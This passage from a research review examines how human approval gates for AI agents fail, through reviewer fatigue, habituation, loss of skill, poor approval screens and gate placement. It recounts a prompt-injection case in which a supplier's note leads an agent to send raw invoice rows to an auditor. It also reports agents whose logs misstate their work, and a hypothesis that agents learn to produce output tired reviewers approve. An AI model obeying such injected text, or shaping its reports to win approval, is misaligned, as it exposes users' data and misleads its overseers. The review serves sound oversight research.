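With Anthropic's figures of 17 and 5 per cent, *r* only has to exceed about 29 per cent. A fresh reviewer whose filter missed two thirds of the dangerous actions would still catch more of them than a tired reviewer who saw them all. This assumes that the number of requests caused the testers' catch rate to drop. Even with a perfect filter, a reviewer who catches 17 per cent is a poor safeguard, so a firm also has to find out why fresh reviewers miss so much.

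### Deadlines and shortcuts among developers

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that when he had three hours to deliver some work, he decided not to read any of the code. He would let the agent generate it, test it afterwards and ship it if it worked. Another said that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. These accounts fit the experiment with pathologists, who gave more weight to the AI's suggestion under time stress.

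In the survey, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher, since people tend not to notice or admit this. About 77 per cent looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 per cent at requests they hadn't expected. This selective attention is sensible as long as dangerous requests are easy to spot.

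Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that care in reviewing code doesn't carry over to reviewing agents' actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference too small to count as real. An action such as copying a password file leaves no trace in the finished code, so even an excellent code reviewer will miss it unless she also checks the action.

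Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, against 43 per cent of those who reported no such awareness. The gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Awareness probably doesn't cause carelessness, and heavy users may differ in ways the survey didn't measure. But firms have little reason to expect that circulating accounts of incidents will do much to reduce careless approvals.

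Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe what developers do when they can't read everything. In interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, they found four shortcuts:

- Developers treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it went on to do.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
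- They skimmed outputs and summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

The last shortcut is the most worrying because it removes scrutiny where the reviewer is least able to notice a mistake. The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Developers who let tests replace reading stressed that the tests had to be good. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and most gave agents small tasks. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, which may matter more now that agents run for hours.

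These three studies rely on self-reports. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead uses records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) on GitHub. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth to 0.79 in the latest tenth.

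Yu and colleagues think habituation, a weakening response to something familiar, explains the rise in approval of agent-written code better than justified trust does. They point out that the reviewers who became more approving also cut their comments the most. But reviewers comment mainly when they find something to fix, so better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, which rules out a general loosening of standards but not an improvement in the agents. The records don't include a measure of code quality, so they can't show which explanation is right.

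### Loss of skill

Reviewers who lose the skill to judge the work can't regain it overnight, as they can recover from tiredness. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system can do by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state. They are therefore least prepared to take over when it fails, and the cases left to them are the rare and difficult ones.

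A valuer who has spent five years reviewing AI drafts may not have built a forecast in that time. Even if she is rested and conscientious, she may not recognise that a growth rate of 8 per cent is high. In that case, the second premise fails even though the third holds.

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent produces too much material, too fast, for anyone to follow in detail, so people fall back on quick habits of judgement. Because the agent does the work, its users also lose practice and lose track of what is going on. Companies may then treat users' hasty approvals as evidence of good performance and train the next version on them. An agent trained this way could learn to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim.

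They answer three objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise steps in a plan that is already running, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but argue that reading explanations uses up attention reviewers are already short of, and that no interface can shorten an overlong shift or supply expertise a reviewer lacks.

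Mitchell and colleagues dispute the remaining objection, that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems, while laws and safety frameworks already require oversight. Training AI on human preferences also depends on the judgement of the people who rate it, and Mitchell and colleagues expect that judgement to weaken.

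Direct evidence on AI agents supports only part of this argument. Anthropic's experiment, published later, supports the claim that scrutiny declines within a session, and the GitHub records are consistent with a decline over months. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues draw mainly on research about chatbots and other kinds of automation, including an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI. Their evidence on agents consists mostly of interviews and developers' own accounts. In Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviews, for example, developers found even small changes hard to make in code they hadn't written, which shows unfamiliarity with the code rather than a loss of programming skill. The training loop is a hypothesis, as Mitchell and colleagues say.

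Their slogan also does not distinguish between two possible causes. A valuer might lose skill because she reviews AI drafts or because she no longer values companies herself. If lack of practice is the cause, she could keep her skill by doing one valuation a month without AI. Mitchell and colleagues recommend exercises of this kind, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to output targets that penalize careful review. These precautions are reasonable, but none of the studies described here tested whether they raise the catch rate of people who review agents.

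### Measuring a reviewer

A firm can test a reviewer most directly by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in the work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind. The share caught is an estimate of the reviewer's catch rate, which can't be calculated from ordinary records because nobody knows how many errors slipped through.

To estimate how often a reviewer catches errors, a firm needs to plant more of them than it might expect. If she catches 14 out of 20, her measured rate is 70 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 88 per cent. Narrowing that range to about ten points either side takes roughly 80 planted errors. The firm also needs to count how many sound proposals she rejects.

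Seeded errors have to resemble real ones. A payment to "Test Supplier" is easier to spot than a genuine account number with two digits swapped, and reviewers may learn to look for the seeded kind. Frequent seeding could also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but then the measured detection rate holds only while the seeding continues. The firm also needs a reliable way to remove every seeded error that reviewers miss, or the test will cause a wrong payment.

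Review time is easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether it falls while the approval rate stays the same, or fails to rise as the work becomes more complex. If a valuer spends two minutes on a 5-page report and two minutes on a 50-page one, she probably hasn't read the longer one. But this check only works if the recorded time is time spent reading. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between opening a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours as comments declined, most likely because requests waited longer in a queue. A reviewer can also leave a document open while she does something else, and tracking her eyes or mouse to prevent this comes close to surveillance.

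The rejection rate is even easier to collect but harder to interpret. The careful payment reviewer rejects 10.6 per cent of all payments. If she learns to halve her false rejections without missing more errors, her rejection rate falls to about 5.7 per cent. If she becomes careless and halves both her false rejections and the share of errors she catches, it falls to 5.3 per cent. A manager who saw only the rejection rate would struggle to tell whether she had improved or got worse. The reviewer could also keep her rejection rate up by rejecting a few payments for trivial reasons.

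Yu and colleagues propose flagging long runs of approvals for a second look. The flag shouldn't count as evidence against the reviewer, because when one payment in 100 is wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 37 per cent chance of approving a given 100 payments in a row. These runs are still a reasonable source for the sample that an expert re-checks.

Mitchell and colleagues add their own measure, which is whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Asking for more is a promising sign of engagement, but a reviewer who knows about the measure can open every attachment without reading any. They warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that people will work to improve the number instead of the review. A firm can reduce these risks by telling reviewers that it plants errors, without saying when, and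 by using missed errors to prompt a break or retraining. It can also pool the results, because eighty planted errors across ten reviewers give a usable catch rate for the gate, but eight per reviewer are far too few to rank anyone.

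## What the reviewer is shown

Even a rested, skilled reviewer can't catch an error that her screen doesn't show. The first premise of the argument for a gate is that the error is visible to the reviewer. Whether it is depends on which facts the approval request includes and how it arranges them. Reviewers catch more errors when a request includes the facts they need. But a clearer or more persuasive request can also make them more confident without making them more accurate.

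### A harmless step in a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* opens with an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the external auditor. Hidden instructions in a note from one supplier lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

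The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Sending the file is forbidden because of what the user said earlier in the job and where the file's contents came from. A prompt that shows only the next step includes neither fact, so even a perfect reviewer would have to guess. She could open the file and would probably notice a page of invoice rows, but this works less well when the agent has merged data from a dozen places and she doesn't know which of it is confidential.

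The researchers call this a cumulative violation, which a reviewer can recognise only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. Wang and colleagues found that most command approvals show a single line of raw text, which can reveal at most a local violation. Commercial agents seem to offer little more. Michael and Roesner compared five of them, according to Salerno and colleagues, and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and decisions by an AI model, with limited transparency.

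### Four approval screens

The researchers who gave the invoice example tested whether a better screen helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media to review requests from an agent that handled e-mail and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions, for 960 in total. Half the requests were malicious.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
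|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

From the first screen to the last, the catch rate rose from 45.0 to 75.8 per cent and the false rejection rate from 8.3 to 14.2 per cent. The catch rate rose by more than five points for each extra point of false rejections, and in the payments example a rise of at least two was enough to be worthwhile. But review time doubled, so someone who answers 50 requests a day would spend about 28 minutes on them instead of 14. That makes the fuller screen easier to justify for a few risky actions than for every command.

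Most of the improvement came from adding information. The second and third screens each contained more facts than the one before, and unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the first and the third. The third screen added both the user's instruction and the log, so the experiment can't show which helped more. People also spent longer on the fuller screens, so some of the gain may come from the extra time.

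The last two screens contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organisation. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the reorganised version. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the difference was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The data are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or a slight harm. Volunteers were about five seconds faster with the reorganised screen, and the interval for that difference only just excluded zero.

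The researchers did not preregister their analysis, so they hadn't committed to a method before they saw the results. The even split between sound and malicious requests is a bigger obstacle to applying the figures at work. Malicious requests are far rarer there, so reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of them than the table shows, and the advantage of the fuller screens may shrink if people stop reading them.

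### How the consent ledger works

The researchers call the fourth screen the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It follows four design principles:

- It quotes the user's original instruction word for word, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
- It shows the exact tool, file and recipient, as recorded by separate software instead of described by the agent. If any of them changes after the review, the system checks again.
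- It combines the pending action and its relevant history into one statement of the consequence.
- It links that statement to the events that support it, and shows any gap in the evidence as a gap.

In the invoice case, the reviewer reads in the statement that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The statement doesn't describe this as a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the consequence with the instruction at the top of the same screen.

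A single statement may be too short for violations that depend on several intermediate steps. The redesign didn't help with these, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 whether they used the ledger or the log. The researchers suggest showing a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such violations, but they haven't tested either.

To write such a statement, the software has to know where every file came from. It records each call that the agent makes and tracks the sources of each file. When the agent writes a new file *z*′ after reading files *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the software applies the rule

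*L*(*z*′) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ),

where *L* is the set of sources behind a file. The new file inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied only a part. This cautious rule stops confidential sources from dropping out of the record. But an honest file of totals also comes from the raw invoices, so the software must check how the agent derived the file as well.

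### Why "unknown" is separate from "allowed"

The software gives each action one of three verdicts. If its record of the file's history is incomplete, the verdict is "unknown". If the record is complete, the verdict is "violation" when the action would break the user's instruction and "allowed" when it would not.

Suppose the agent processes the invoices with an outside program that leaves no record. The software then can't determine what report.csv contains. If it marked the action as allowed, the reviewer would see missing evidence presented as evidence of safety. If it marked every such action as a violation, she would see many false alarms and might learn to ignore real violations.

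In a test on 120 unsafe actions, the software labelled 107 as violations and 6 as unknown, and missed 7. If it had treated unknown cases as allowed, 13 unsafe actions would have got through. On 120 safe actions, it raised 5 false alerts and labelled 2 as unknown. The actions were scripted variations on 24 scenarios, so they are less varied than the totals suggest.

The researchers also used the software as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknown cases. In tests on two small open AI models, the gate reduced the number of malicious runs with unsafe actions from 52 to 6 out of 120 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for Qwen3 8B. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks with the gate. The gate needed no human reviewer, so a firm with good records could let software stop the clear violations.

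Records are often incomplete, however. When the researchers removed part of the data, blocking every unknown case cut the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7 per cent. They propose sending unknown cases to a person instead, with a note of what evidence is missing. This seems a sensible use of a reviewer's limited attention, because she may be able to ask a colleague what the outside program did. But nobody has measured how well reviewers judge these cases.

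The ledger may also give reviewers false confidence. Every consequence statement in the experiment with volunteers was correct, but in real use the software will miss some violations. The screen may then show a tidy but incomplete account of a dangerous action, and a reviewer might trust that account more than she would trust a long log. The researchers recommend testing this in an experiment with deliberately wrong statements.

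### Clearer displays and false confidence

A display can be easier to use without making people better at catching errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web for its user. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study.

The first study used the agent's standard display, which lists its steps with short summaries. In one task, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, which occurred six times, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a food order when the cart held two, and the participant believed the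 log.

The second study compared three ways to summarise the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked text and 65 per cent with the specification. The designs were tested on different tasks, so part of the gap may reflect how hard the tasks were.

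Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A valuer could make the same mistake with a draft that uses a suitable method, includes comparable companies and discounts the cash flows in the right order. Those steps would all look right in a flowchart even though the 8 per cent growth rate is wrong.

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full list of steps in one display and compared it with the standard display. Participants who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall, participants were right in 37 of 48 judgements with the new display, compared with 35 with the standard one. However, when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

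The effect was −0.65 standard deviations for the time taken to find errors, 0.18 for accuracy and 0.85 for confidence in wrong answers that participants accepted. With only 12 participants, all three estimates are imprecise. The interval for time includes zero, and the interval for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting two more right answers.

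The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers placed these marks by hand, based on the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. They suspect the ticks contributed to the false confidence. The consent ledger avoids this fault because it uses recorded events. Confidence also matched accuracy slightly better among volunteers who had the ledger than among those who had the log. The two experiments differ too much for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that an approval screen shouldn't display the agent's claims as if someone had checked them.

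### Explanations for and against an answer

An explanation gives the reviewer more to read, and it can persuade her whether or not the answer is right. Two experiments measured this with answers that were wrong half the time. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 American adults were given eight difficult factual questions, each with a response from a fictional AI system. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), five groups of 25 people judged an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't solve these problems themselves.

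The table restates both sets of results as catch rates and false rejection rates. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before giving its answer.

| Experiment | Shown with the answer | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| | Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| | Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| | Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |
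| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| | Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% |
| | Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| | Reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% |
| | Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% |

In both experiments, an ordinary explanation made people reject fewer answers, whether correct or incorrect. False rejections fell by more than the catch rate did, so explanations can still be useful at a gate where delays do more harm than errors. But a firm that wants to catch more errors may do worse by adding them.

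Palod and colleagues describe one-sided explanations as a cause of "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their results, false trust was highest when people saw no explanation, at 47.3 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent when they saw an argument for the answer. The share was lower with the argument because it led people to accept many more right answers and only slightly more wrong ones.

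Showing people arguments for and against the answer was more promising. They caught more errors and rejected fewer right answers than people who saw the answer alone. The improvement in catch rate was about seven judgements out of roughly 100 in each group, which could easily be chance. Showing both sides would be easy to try. The valuation draft could give the case for 8 per cent growth and the best reason to doubt it, which might be that the figure comes from the seller.

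People do take account of an explanation's content when it has an obvious fault. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included both the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants still agreed with 69.7 per cent of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3 per cent of those with consistent explanations.

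### Gaps in a chain of reasoning

Contradictions are easier to notice than missing steps. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted errors in an AI's step-by-step reasoning about moral situations, each shown as a picture with a short text. They gave each of 800 participants one example and asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69.0 per cent of the examples with a contradiction, 66.3 per cent of those with an invented detail and 39.4 per cent of those with an omission. They also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the examples with sound reasoning, so some of the apparent detections were probably guesses.

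The untested growth rate in the valuation is closest to an omission, since the draft never gives a reason for it. Park and colleagues also examined reasoning from six AI models and found that omissions were the most common error. Reviewers are therefore worst at noticing the type of error they are most likely to encounter. Moral judgement is very different from company valuation, and a professional may do better because she may know which steps to expect. However, nobody at a real gate asks her whether a particular chain of reasoning contains an error, which may make omissions harder to notice.

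Phrases such as "without doubt" in the reasoning lowered participants' odds of reporting an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording. The phrases had little effect on participants' agreement with the verdict or their trust in the system. A firm could remove such phrases from approval requests at almost no cost.

Breaking the reasoning into clear steps doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) introduces a format in which each step contains its own goal, premises and result, so that a user can check and correct it separately. Eighty people reviewed four AI solutions, two of them wrong, to school-level maths problems. Those given the new format found it more useful and easier to use than ordinary step-by-step text.

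People shown the new format didn't perform better, however. They judged 62 per cent of solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for those shown ordinary text. When people had recognised a mistake, their feedback led to a correct answer 36 per cent of the time with the new format and 60 per cent with ordinary text. Neither difference was statistically significant. More worryingly for an approval gate, only 13 of the 37 people with the new format ever recognised a mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. The samples are small, but the results don't support the idea that people check better because they like the format more. Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out the benefit, since the new format produced about three times as much text.

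### Sources that few people open

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, showing sources without an explanation worked best. It raised the catch rate from 21.8 to 31.8 per cent and also reduced false rejections. Unlike an explanation, a source lets the reviewer check the answer against something the AI didn't write. Adding an explanation to the sources lowered the catch rate to 23.1 per cent, perhaps because people felt they had already read enough.

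Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened at least one source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but opened none. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful people may account for some of this difference. Questions took an average of 2.1 minutes when participants opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. Even participants who clicked failed to correct the AI's wrong answers nearly two thirds of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

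People who don't click on a source may treat it only as a sign of quality. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one or five. Citations increased trust even when they were picked at random, but people who checked them reported less trust. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a preregistered experiment with a nationally representative US sample, also found that links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were wrong or invented. Both studies measured trust, which doesn't show how many errors people would have caught.

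The valuer's draft might cite "management forecast, page 14" beside the growth rate. She needs to know that the seller wrote that forecast, but she finds out only if she opens the citation. Otherwise, the citation makes the rate look better supported than it is. The draft could print the relevant sentence and its author next to the rate, much as the consent ledger highlights the events behind its statement. None of these experiments isolated the effect of doing this on the catch rate.

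## Where in the work the gate is placed

The position of a gate affects what the reviewer can see and how much work must be redone if she rejects it. A valuer who rejects an unsupported growth rate before the AI builds its forecast loses a few minutes, whereas if she finds it in the finished report, the AI has to redo the forecast, the valuation and much of the text. But the finished report also contains errors that she could not have found in a plan, such as a misplaced decimal point.

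### Four places for a gate

A firm can put a gate on the question, the method or plan, each action, or the finished product.

| Gate on | What the valuer decides | What she can still change cheaply | What she can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Whether to value the whole company or a minority stake | Everything | Whether the data can answer the question |
| The method or plan | Whether the method suits the company, and where the growth rate comes from | The whole analysis | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
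| Each action | Whether the AI may e-mail the draft to the seller | That one action | How the action fits into the job, unless the request shows it |
| The finished product | Whether the report may go to the client | The wording, and whether to release it | Anything the report leaves out |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single command. But at an action gate, the facts needed to judge an action may lie outside it, as the supplier invoices showed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore uses the two gates for different purposes. The user previews the plan before any consequential work begins, and confirms a single step when it is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

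For reversible work, a sensible rule is to have a person decide where no later check would reveal a mistake. *Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (2026) describes Socioscope, a social-science project that interviews people from initiatives for social change. Researchers always decide which initiatives to include, because that choice shapes the sample. If they wrongly excluded one, there would be no interview to reveal the mistake. An AI model drafts the summary of each initiative, because a later reader can easily check it.

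### Approving plans and approving steps

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes oversight of every action as "already showing strain" and lists review of plans before execution among the alternatives. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they engage with them, but a plan that looks right can still be wrong.

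*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested gates at the planning and execution stages with 248 people and an AI assistant that handled six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the assistant's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

Taking part at either stage helped people repair faulty plans and wrong actions. It didn't help them judge when to trust the assistant, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them. On some tasks, people's edits made the plan worse, so a plan gate that allows edits can introduce errors as well as remove them. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than today's models, so people now have fewer obvious faults to repair and perhaps more chances to make a good plan worse.

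A gate can also sit between the plan and the finished product. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 3 of a 30-step job, and every later step depends on that one. If the user checks only at the end, the agent must redo 28 steps, but if she checks after step 10, it must redo only 8. Each check also takes time, so the best spacing depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how long a check takes.

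In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model that spaces checks to minimise expected total time. They tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Intermediate checks cut the time per task by 13.54 per cent compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. In an earlier study with eight people, one participant said that if he had to check every step he would "rather do it myself". These results concern time and preference, and a schedule that saves time doesn't necessarily catch more errors.

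### Early and late gates compared

In *AutoResearchClaw*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes a machine-learning research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. They ran it on ten topics and varied the stages at which experts gave guidance. The system produced no valid paper on some topics. A valid paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Stages with guidance | Number of stages | Valid papers | Accepted papers | Mean score |
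|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8 | 2 | 4.03 |
| Early: literature, hypotheses, design | 3 | 8 | 3 | 4.28 |
| Late: results, draft, final check | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5.08 |
| Literature, design, final check | 3 | 10 | 5 | 5.03 |
| All six early and late stages above | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.27 |
| Boundaries between phases | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4.86 |
| Every stage | 23 | 10 | 5 | 5.19 |

Early and late guidance fixed different problems. On one topic, early guidance cut an experiment from 240 conditions to a feasible 60. Late guidance limited the conclusions to what the system had measured, but it couldn't supply evidence the experiment hadn't produced.

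On another topic, the unguided system compared eight ways of testing a statistical model and got zero for all eight. The zeros were real measurements, so they passed an automatic check for invented numbers, and the system wrote a complete paper around them. A reviewer could reject the paper or tone down its claims, but only a new experiment could answer the question. With guidance, the system first checked whether the methods gave different results.

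Liu and colleagues conclude that a few well-placed interventions work better than approval at every stage. The scores fit this conclusion, but the difference in accepted papers, seven against five, could easily be chance. The system also received the same guidance at the six key stages in both cases. Requiring approval at every stage mostly added bare approvals, and it isn't obvious why those would make a paper worse.

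*Agon* (2026), a paper on a rival research system, points out that the interventions were scripted, with no live reviewer. The experiment therefore measures how much good advice helps at each stage. It can't show whether a real reviewer would have noticed the problem, or how much attention she would have had left after 23 requests. The benchmark also relies on an AI judge, and *Agon* cites a comparison in which AI reviewers gave papers an average score of 7.73, while human experts gave the same papers 6.01.

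### Approving the method before seeing the results

Another advantage of early gates is that the reviewer doesn't yet know what answer the method will give. Pre-commitment means recording one's own judgement, or a choice of method, before seeing the AI's answer or the results. Clinicians pre-commit to a judgement when they write down a diagnosis before looking at the AI's. At a gate on the method, the reviewer pre-commits by approving how the AI will do the analysis before seeing the results.

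Suppose the valuer works for the seller and sees that the seller's forecast gives a value of 50 million and an independent forecast gives 38 million. She may find reasons to prefer the seller's forecast without noticing that the higher value is influencing her. If she had approved the independent forecast before seeing either value, she would have to reverse a recorded decision to get the higher one.

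HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) applies this idea to AI-assisted social science. AI agents propose questions, criticise methods and draft papers from existing datasets. The system stops for human approval at three gates: the choice of question, the identification strategy (the argument for why a pattern in the data shows cause and effect), and publication. The researcher must choose the question before seeing any estimates and approve the strategy before seeing the final ones. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compare this to preregistration, which is often voluntary, whereas HLER's software enforces the order.

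The commitment covers only one run, however. Zhu and Wang (2026) warn in *HLER*, an earlier paper on the system, that a researcher could test many questions and report only the one that gave a significant result. A run costs at most about $1.50, so 20 runs cost at most about $30. If none of the effects is real and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, 20 runs have a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one false positive. The system logs the questions nobody pursued, but this helps only if the researcher discloses the logs from every run.

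The earlier version had gates only on the question and on publication. Its clearest improvement came from software that gave the AI an inventory of the dataset before it proposed questions. With the inventory, 69 of 79 proposed questions (87 per cent) were feasible, compared with 34 of 82 (41 per cent) without it. It makes sense for a computer to check what it can before the gate, such as whether a variable exists, and to leave the reviewer what needs judgement.

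### The HLER experiment

In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported 280 runs of the newer system, 200 in the main experiment and 80 in a follow-up. The main experiment compared HLER with an unconstrained version on four datasets, with 25 runs of each version per dataset. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the reasoning agents they shared had the same instructions.

The versions differed in two ways. HLER had the three human gates and AI agents that worked only at those gates, while the unconstrained version moved from stage to stage by itself. HLER also prepared data and calculated estimates with fixed code that gives the same output every time, while the unconstrained version let the AI write that code. Three experts assessed each run on three criteria, and the majority decided.

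| Share of runs | HLER | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Question not feasible with the data | 17% | 63% |
| Causal argument not credible | 35% | 69% |
| Results, text or references inconsistent | 22% | 71% |
| **Counted as a failure** | **16%** | **72%** |

The drop from 72 to 16 per cent is far too large to be due to chance. But the gates and the deterministic code changed together, so this comparison can't show how much the gates contributed.

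The kinds of failure don't settle the question either. Invented references and other fabrications were the main fault in 21 unconstrained runs and 3 HLER runs. Misinterpreted results were the main fault in 18 unconstrained runs and 3 HLER runs. Errors in processing data or running code, which deterministic code should prevent most directly, were the main fault in one run of each version. The unconstrained version did equally well on these errors without deterministic components, although Zhu and colleagues take the result as confirmation that such components are reliable. Each failed run is counted only under its most serious fault, so the counts may leave out smaller processing errors.

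HLER failed less often on every dataset:

| Dataset | HLER failures | Unconstrained failures | Papers on PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank (health) | 12% | 64% | 18,601 |
| China Health and Nutrition Survey | 16% | 72% | 15,772 |
| China Health and Retirement Longitudinal Study | 20% | 64% | 5,175 |
| Population registers from Qing-dynasty Liaoning | 16% | 88% | 2 |

Zhu and colleagues expected the largest benefit on data that was rare in the AI's training. They used the number of papers on PubMed, a database of medical research, as a rough measure of familiarity. The gap is largest for the Qing registers, as they expected. But it is smallest for the retirement survey, which has fewer papers than the other two modern datasets, so the support for their expectation comes from one unusual dataset out of four.

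### How the runs were scored

HLER's overall failure rate of 16 per cent is lower than its failure rate on any single criterion. This looks impossible, because a run with no credible causal argument should count as a failure.

The scoring rule explains this, because a run fails only if a critical defect remains in work that the system approved or advanced. If the researcher at a gate spots a flaw and withholds the study, the run counts as successful containment. At least 19 of the 100 HLER runs lacked a credible causal argument and still didn't count as failures. Most likely, someone withheld those studies, though the experts may have considered some of the defects less than critical. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many studies the gates stopped.

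Containment is reasonable to measure, but the unconstrained version could not receive credit for it. If every run that missed a criterion counted as a failure, HLER's rate would be at least 35 per cent and the gap would shrink from 56 points to at most 37.

The rule also ignores false rejections, so a researcher could bring the failure rate to zero by withholding every study. In addition, the experts weren't supposed to know which version had produced a run, but a record that ends with a human refusal reveals it.

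### What the gates contributed

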